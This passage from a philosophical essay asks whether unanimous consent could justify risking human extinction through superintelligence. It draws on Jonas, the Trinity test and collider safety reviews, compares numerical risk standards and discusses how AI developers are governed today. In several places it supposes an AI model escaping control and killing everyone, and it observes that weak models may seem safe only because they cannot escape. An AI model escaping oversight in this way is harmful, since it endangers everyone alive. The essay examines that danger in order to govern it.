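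The idea that keeping humanity going has value seems more plausible than the idea that each of us should help to fill the galaxy, but it gives us a weaker reason to avoid extinction. Languages sometimes disappear because their speakers prefer to raise their children in another one, and although this is sad, few of us would say that the parents did wrong. So this value might not be enough to require unwilling people to have children. It could still be enough to rule out gambling with humanity to get richer, since giving up the gamble is a much smaller sacrifice.

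### The wager Jonas forbids

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the most direct answer to the question of unanimous consent. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he argues that earlier ethics took human existence for granted because nobody had the power to end it. Kant's test rules out an act if we can't imagine everybody acting the same way without contradicting ourselves. Jonas points out that we can consistently imagine a generation that enjoys itself and leaves nobody behind, so Kant's test can't forbid ending humanity.

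Jonas therefore proposes a new rule, that we act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". Our power to change the world has outgrown our ability to foresee the results, and he takes this ignorance as a reason for restraint. In his later book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he says that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never be "made a stake in the hazards of action" (quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*).

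Jonas first accepts that we can't avoid taking some risks with other people's interests, since almost anything we do might affect them. But in a passage in *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)*, the University of Vienna's set of extracts from the German edition, he says we may risk everything other people have only to prevent the greatest evil, and only for their sake. Bringing about the greatest good doesn't justify it. Jonas thinks this excludes the great ventures of technology, because people undertake them to improve on what they already have and even, at their most ambitious, to create a paradise on Earth.

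Bostrom would call superintelligence a rescue from ageing and disease. Jonas could answer that these kill individuals, and that the species has always survived the deaths of its members. Aaronson's hope that AI will save us from other existential dangers fits the exception better, provided those dangers are real and large enough. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, humanity would be at stake whatever we did, and it would be absurd to read Jonas as forbidding us to deflect it.

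The rule about other people's interests doesn't cover a unanimous gamble, though, because each person is staking her own life. Jonas still forbids the gamble because he distinguishes a person from the species. He thinks an individual's right to take his own life is open to argument and must be conceded in some circumstances, but that humanity never has such a right. He wasn't hostile to the individual's claim. Jonas (1981), in *Prawo do śmierci*, the Polish version of an essay on the right to die, begins by remarking how strange it is that anyone should have to defend such a right, when every other right can seem an extension of the right to life.

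Each person's right to die doesn't imply that all 8 billion people have that right together, because when one person dies, there are still others who can keep promises, look after children and be held to account. Jonas thinks human beings are the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility for what they do, which makes us "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world". If the last of us died, nothing that we know of could act rightly or wrongly. Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux (2020) explain in *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology* that Jonas thinks we owe the survival of humanity to the "idea of Man", which requires that there be human beings, and not to any particular future people. He therefore avoids the non-identity problem and the problem that people who never exist have no complaint.

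Jonas also disagrees with Sidgwick about a future that contains more misery than happiness. Adding up the value of those lives, as Sidgwick does, would favour extinction. Jonas says that humanity ought to continue even then, and even if people behaved badly more often than well. This is very hard to accept. If we knew that our descendants would mostly wish they had never been born, it would be cruel to insist on having them so that the universe would still contain responsibility. Jonas can soften this a little, because he also requires that later people be able to live in a truly human way. The same requirement would forbid a gamble that risked leaving them comfortable but no longer capable of responsibility.

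Jonas admits that only metaphysics could explain why a universe with responsibility in it should be better than one without, if nobody would be there to miss it. Tiarsmith considers Jonas's argument untenable but tries to save the conclusion. Tiarsmith thinks Narveson can't hold that a moral principle binds us absolutely and also not care whether anyone is left to follow it. But a doctor can believe that sick people must be treated without wanting there always to be sick people. Jonas would reply that responsibility, unlike illness, is worth having for its own sake. Many of us would agree, but he needed to prove it. Jonas's argument also assumes that no other responsible beings exist. If a superintelligence replaced us and could itself take moral responsibility, the universe would still have responsibility in it, and Jonas would need a different reason to mind that we were gone.

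The word "never" in Jonas's principle is also too strict. Häggström would accept an extinction risk of 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, and someone who refused even that could hardly do anything. The principle is more sensible as a ban on knowingly staking humanity, at odds people would take seriously, for the sake of improvement. Read this way, it is also easier to accept as a rule about technology than as a rule about having children, because a duty to continue the species might eventually require someone to go through a pregnancy she didn't want, while refraining from launching a superintelligence requires nothing of the kind.

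### What the voters can't give away

The limits of consent are clear even if these arguments are wrong. If Healey is right, consent cancels only duties owed to the person who gives it, and duties owed to other people or to nobody in particular remain. That is why an owner's permission may not be enough to justify burning a great painting.

Unanimous consent would answer every adult's complaint that somebody had endangered her without asking. If Narveson and Finneron-Burns are right that nobody else has a complaint, no objection would remain. If Sidgwick is right, the loss of 500 trillion future lives would still matter, whatever the voters agreed. Jonas's duty to make sure that there are people would also still hold, because the people alive now can't excuse themselves from it.

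Even if everyone alive agreed, there may still be an objection on behalf of the dead. The philosopher Günther Anders thought extinction would be a "second death" for everyone who had ever lived, because nobody would remember them. A scientist who spent 40 years on a problem for others to finish, or a mother who worked so that her grandchildren could have an easier life, presumably wanted humanity to continue. Their hopes probably couldn't oblige billions of people to have children, but the living can't waive those hopes by agreeing among themselves.

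A unanimous gamble is still not necessarily wrong. Someone who counts future lives might approve of it if she thought superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers for millions of years. But she would be weighing the 500 trillion future lives, and the agreement of 8 billion people to risk their own would hardly affect the result.

### Children, and people who say no

About 2.4 billion people are under 18, and most of their parents would have good reason to refuse on their behalf. Judging by the polls, many adults would also refuse for themselves. No company will ever have unanimous consent, but imagining it helps us work out what consent can justify.

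If some of the people at risk are unwilling, critics of the companies don't need to win the argument about future generations. All three of the positions that Torres describes condemn killing people against their will. Equivalence theorists regard killing everyone as the worst catastrophe, because no other could kill as many people. Further-loss theorists agree that the deaths would be terrible, though they think extinction would involve other losses too. Even Benatar, who would like humanity to die out, opposes killing people to bring that about. The exceptions are a few fringe groups that would murder everyone for the sake of the environment.

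Finneron-Burns's contractualism leads to the same answer, since pain and early death are among the reasons it allows. A woman who doesn't want to die can object to being killed without appealing to the distant future. Her objection would be no weaker if she were infertile, or if we knew a comet would destroy the Earth the day after she would otherwise have died of old age.

It is also a safer objection for her to rely on. Suppose a company calculated that launching a superintelligence now had a 10% chance of killing everyone, but that waiting would slightly raise the chance of some other disaster ending the species later. If only the number of future lives mattered, the company might be right to launch even if every living person refused. Jonas saw that logic alone doesn't forbid sacrificing the present for the future, any more than it forbids sacrificing the future for the present. The people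 who would die in such a launch need an objection that a large enough number of unborn people can't simply outweigh, and the most obvious one is that it is wrong to kill someone who doesn't want to die.

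## If consent is not the test, what should decide?

An airline doesn't ask the people under its flight paths for permission, but its planes have to meet safety standards. Perhaps a technology that endangers everyone should also have to meet a standard, whether or not anyone has consented to the risk. Physicists have twice had to judge whether their own work might destroy the world, both times without an agreed standard.

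### Three in a million

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, worried that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion produced energy faster than the air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, a senior colleague. Hans Bethe, another physicist, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in 1982, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

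The report that Häggström quotes, which calls for further work, dates from August 1946, a year after the Trinity test. The physicists at the test relied on earlier calculations, including some by Emil Konopinski, who co-wrote the report. The report concluded that heated air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion (Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the summary). Teller, another co-author, had written in October 1945 that the risk was greater at the first test because the physicists then had to extrapolate further from known facts.

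In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, can't see how any calculation could have produced this figure, since the 1946 report contains no probability. When Kent asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives the figure as 3 in 100,000, ten times higher.

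In 1945, a three-in-a-million risk of extinction amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than died in the war on a typical day. Compton's limit might therefore have been defensible, but he seems to have chosen it himself, and the project was under great pressure to go ahead. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) explains that if the army had postponed the test, President Truman would have begun negotiations at Potsdam without knowing whether he had a working bomb. Hours before the explosion, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world.

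Still, the physicists were right about the atmosphere, and a public vote would not have made their calculations any better.

### Safety reviews for particle colliders

In 1999 some people feared that a new collider at Brookhaven might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space all the time. The Moon has survived them for 4.5 billion years, so such collisions can't be very dangerous.

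From evidence like this, the groups worked out the highest risk the collider could pose. One put it at 1 in 50 million over ten years. The other gave several figures, depending on its assumptions, and said that even 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, the second group withdrew the remark and reduced its most cautious figure to 1 in 100,000.

Kent multiplied these figures by the world's population, then about 6 billion. A risk of 1 in 50 million comes to 120 deaths on average, and 1 in 100,000 comes to 60,000. He thinks no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd". The results would be misleading as estimates of deaths, because the risk figures are upper bounds and the true risk may have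 been zero. But Kent seems right that an upper bound is reassuring by itself only if we would accept a risk that large.

CERN faced similar fears about its Large Hadron Collider. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already produced as many comparable collisions on Earth as about 100,000 complete LHC programmes would. But a dangerous object made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider could move slowly enough to stay. They answered that very dense stars would have stopped the fast objects, and those stars still exist. They concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

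CERN's management commissioned this review, and four of its five authors worked at CERN. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), their conclusion was considerably stronger than that of the physics paper it relied on, and a CERN committee then described the review as "proof".

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a more general criticism. When a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the chance only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

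P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. One of the Brookhaven arguments needed about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it was wrong somewhere. The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years before anyone noticed a gap in the case for its safety. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Two researchers who corrected for this still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

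*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) says that the upper bound on the LHC's risk depends mostly on the chance that its safety assessment is wrong, perhaps 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. The actual risk could be much lower, since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Ord and his co-authors also note that independent arguments can compensate for flaws in one another, as they partly did for the LHC.

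The collider physicists could point to billions of years of similar collisions in nature. AI developers are in a worse position because training a superintelligence has no natural precedent.

### Weighing costs and benefits

Under one standard, a project may go ahead if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. The expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Of the four standards here, only this one always counts what people lose when a project stops, such as the cures that a delayed AI system might have found.

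Kent accepts that his criticism of the colliders left out their benefits, which might include a discovery that saves many lives. But he points out that benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible, and the laboratories had told the public the risk was negligible.

The results of a cost-benefit analysis are only as reliable as the numbers used in it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, consider the method poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high. It also has the fault Hansson found in ordinary risk analysis, that large benefits to some people can outweigh the deaths of others.

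### Limits on risk

Safety regulators often set numerical limits instead. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples:

- In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should be no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour.
- In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

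When a risk falls between the two British figures, an operator must make it as low as reasonably practicable. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the main court case on this phrase concerned the roof and sides of a road in a coal mine. The judges held that the owner must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it, giving less weight to cost as the risk grows.

The nuclear limits weren't meant for accidents that kill everyone, so Kent adapts a British rule on radioactive waste. The rule sets a limit of 1 in a million a year, typically for accidents that would kill about five people. Killing 6 billion people is at least 1.2 billion times worse, so the limit should be at least 1.2 billion times lower. That makes it roughly 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year, or lower if future lives count.

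This limit may be impossible to apply, because nobody can be 99.9999999999999% sure that a safety argument contains no mistake. Kent replies that laboratories could have reduced the Brookhaven bounds a great deal if they had done more research before starting. More research would help, but it probably wouldn't lower the bounds to 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>.

Some people involved in collider policy preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent objects that one danger doesn't justify adding another. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year couldn't defend itself by pointing out that everyone dies of something.

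### Precaution and the burden of proof

Under the mildest form of the precautionary principle, we needn't be certain of a serious danger before acting to prevent it. A stronger form, which Häggström applies to AI, puts the burden of proof on the developer.

A burden of proof is little use until we know how much proof is enough. One group of physicists wrote that the Brookhaven collider was safe "beyond reasonable doubt". Courts use this phrase in murder trials, where many people would accept 99% certainty of guilt. By the same measure, a company could prove its model safe while leaving a 1% chance that everyone dies. So this standard needs a numerical limit too, or something like one.

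Precaution also seems to lead back to the paralysis problem, since nobody can prove that any act is harmless. Ord and colleagues discuss dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for this to destroy the world, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, and the two risks cancel out. The risks don't cancel out for superintelligence, because critics can describe how it might kill people.

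Precaution gives less guidance when both options are clearly dangerous. Hofbauer (2024), in *Governing Prometheus*, thinks that every version of the precautionary principle has serious limitations for climate change. Cooling the planet artificially could do serious harm, but so could letting it heat up. If Aaronson is right about the dangers AI might prevent, then developing AI and forgoing it are both dangerous too.

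### Small steps and a way back

Van de Poel, who doubts that informed consent works for nuclear power, treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. He proposed 16 conditions for carrying out such an experiment responsibly, based on the principles that doctors and medical researchers follow.

Several conditions concern how to learn safely. There should be no other reasonable way to get the knowledge. The people in charge should monitor what happens, contain the risks, increase the scale gradually, and be able and willing to stop. They should also avoid lock-in and anything that weakens society's ability to recover. Other conditions protect the people exposed, who should be informed, have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw. Hazards and benefits should be shared fairly, and any harm should be reversible or, if not, compensated.

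Van de Poel therefore keeps parts of informed consent without requiring each person's agreement. He also wants a democratically legitimate body to approve the experiment, so his standard still depends partly on what people agree to.

Hofbauer argues that lock-in isn't wrong in itself, and that we should ask which values a technology would make permanent and how far people could reverse them. That seems right for technologies that people survive. The eradication of smallpox is permanent, for example, and few people object to it. But these questions don't seem to fit extinction, which would leave nobody to hold any values.

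Small steps are a good way to learn about dangers that grow gradually. An engineer can drive one lorry over a bridge, then two, and watch for cracks. But a weak AI model might be harmless only because it can't escape, and then we would learn very little from it about a model that can.

### A training run with a 1% risk

Suppose a company wants to spend 100 days training a new model. Its scientists and several independent experts agree there is a 1% chance the model will escape and kill everyone. If it doesn't, it will help cure diseases. The company could instead wait a year and do safety research that would halve the risk.

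Starting now would cause 80 million deaths on average. About 170,000 people die each day, so the benefits would outweigh those deaths if the model prevented as many deaths as now occur in 16 months. Bostrom would probably think that achievable. But waiting a year would save 40 million lives on average, and about 62 million people die in a year. Starting now would therefore be better than waiting only if the model prevented about two-thirds of all deaths in its first year, which is hard to believe of any medicine. Counting Sagan's 500 trillion future people would make the case for waiting far stronger, unless something else was likely to wipe us out in the meantime.

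The run's risk is 100 times the upper British nuclear limit and too high even by Compton's figure. At the aviation rate, the allowable risk for 2,400 hours of training would be about 1 in 400,000, and the run's risk is more than 4,000 times that.

The company can't meet a burden of proof either, because its own scientists think the model might kill everyone. It also fails several of van de Poel's conditions, since people couldn't withdraw or be compensated, and the harm would be irreversible.

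The table compares this case with one where the company puts the risk at one in a million:

| Standard | 1% risk | Claimed risk of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits | Wait, unless the model would prevent about two-thirds of deaths in its first year | Probably go ahead |
| British nuclear limits | Unacceptable | On the edge of broadly acceptable |
| Kent's limit | Forbidden | Forbidden |
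| Burden of proof on the developer | Not met | Depends on the evidence |
| Van de Poel's conditions | Not met | Still doubtful, because the harm is irreversible |

So the standards nearly agree about a 1% risk, despite starting from very different ideas. Under all of them, the company should at least wait for the safety research. They disagree when the claimed risk is very small, and then the quality of the evidence matters most. If there is a 1% chance that the company's safety argument is wrong, and a 1% chance of extinction if it is, the real risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times what the company claims.

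### What developers and governments use

AI developers mostly don't state how much risk they will accept. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. One example is the ability to help an untrained person build a biological weapon. A model that reaches such a threshold could do serious harm, but the threshold doesn't specify how likely that harm is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance, and recommended stating the maximum risk it would accept as a probability and a severity.

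Many developers also measure how much a model adds to existing risk, sometimes by comparing it with a competitor's model. Each new model can then look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising.

Some developers prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British law requires nuclear operators to have one. Google DeepMind's safety framework calls for one before the company releases a model that has reached certain thresholds, but this is the company's own rule, and companies can change their rules. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

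Outside evaluators are becoming more common, but mostly because companies invite them in. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting evaluators from other organisations work inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI, the news agency ANI reported that month. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court.

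A few rules for AI developers are legally binding. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers the largest developers, takes effect in January 2027. California's law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, but sets no limit on how likely such an incident can be. The European law sets no numerical limit either, so a company could obey both without having a fixed answer to whether a 1% risk is too high.

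### Who sets the limit?

Someone who defends consent can reply that somebody still has to apply these standards. They have to decide how much a cure is worth, choose between a risk limit of 1 in a million and 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>, and judge whether the evidence is good enough. Compton apparently chose his own limit, and CERN chose its own reviewers. If an AI company sets its own limit and picks its own reviewers, people are still subject to a decision they had no part in.

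This reply is right that the question of authority returns. Kent makes much the same complaint about colliders. Physicists know more than the rest of us about strangelets, but not about how many lives it is worth risking to learn about quarks. He thinks policy on catastrophes should follow the majority's view. He wants people to agree on limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and he wants experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. A public body could then set the limits, and independent scientists could judge whether a project stayed within them.

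But people can accept a regulator's right to set a limit and still think it set the wrong one. A regulator that let a power station impose a 1% annual risk of death on its neighbours would be doing its job very badly, even if voters had chosen every member. A standard that doesn't depend on agreement gives people grounds to criticise whoever is in charge, including a majority.

We can also condemn the run with a 1% risk without settling who has authority, since it exceeds every numerical limit discussed here. Who has authority matters much more when a company claims that its risk is one in a million. Reasonable people could accept or reject that risk, and someone without a stake in the answer has to check the claim. At present, the company mostly decides for itself whether its estimate is right and whether the risk is acceptable.
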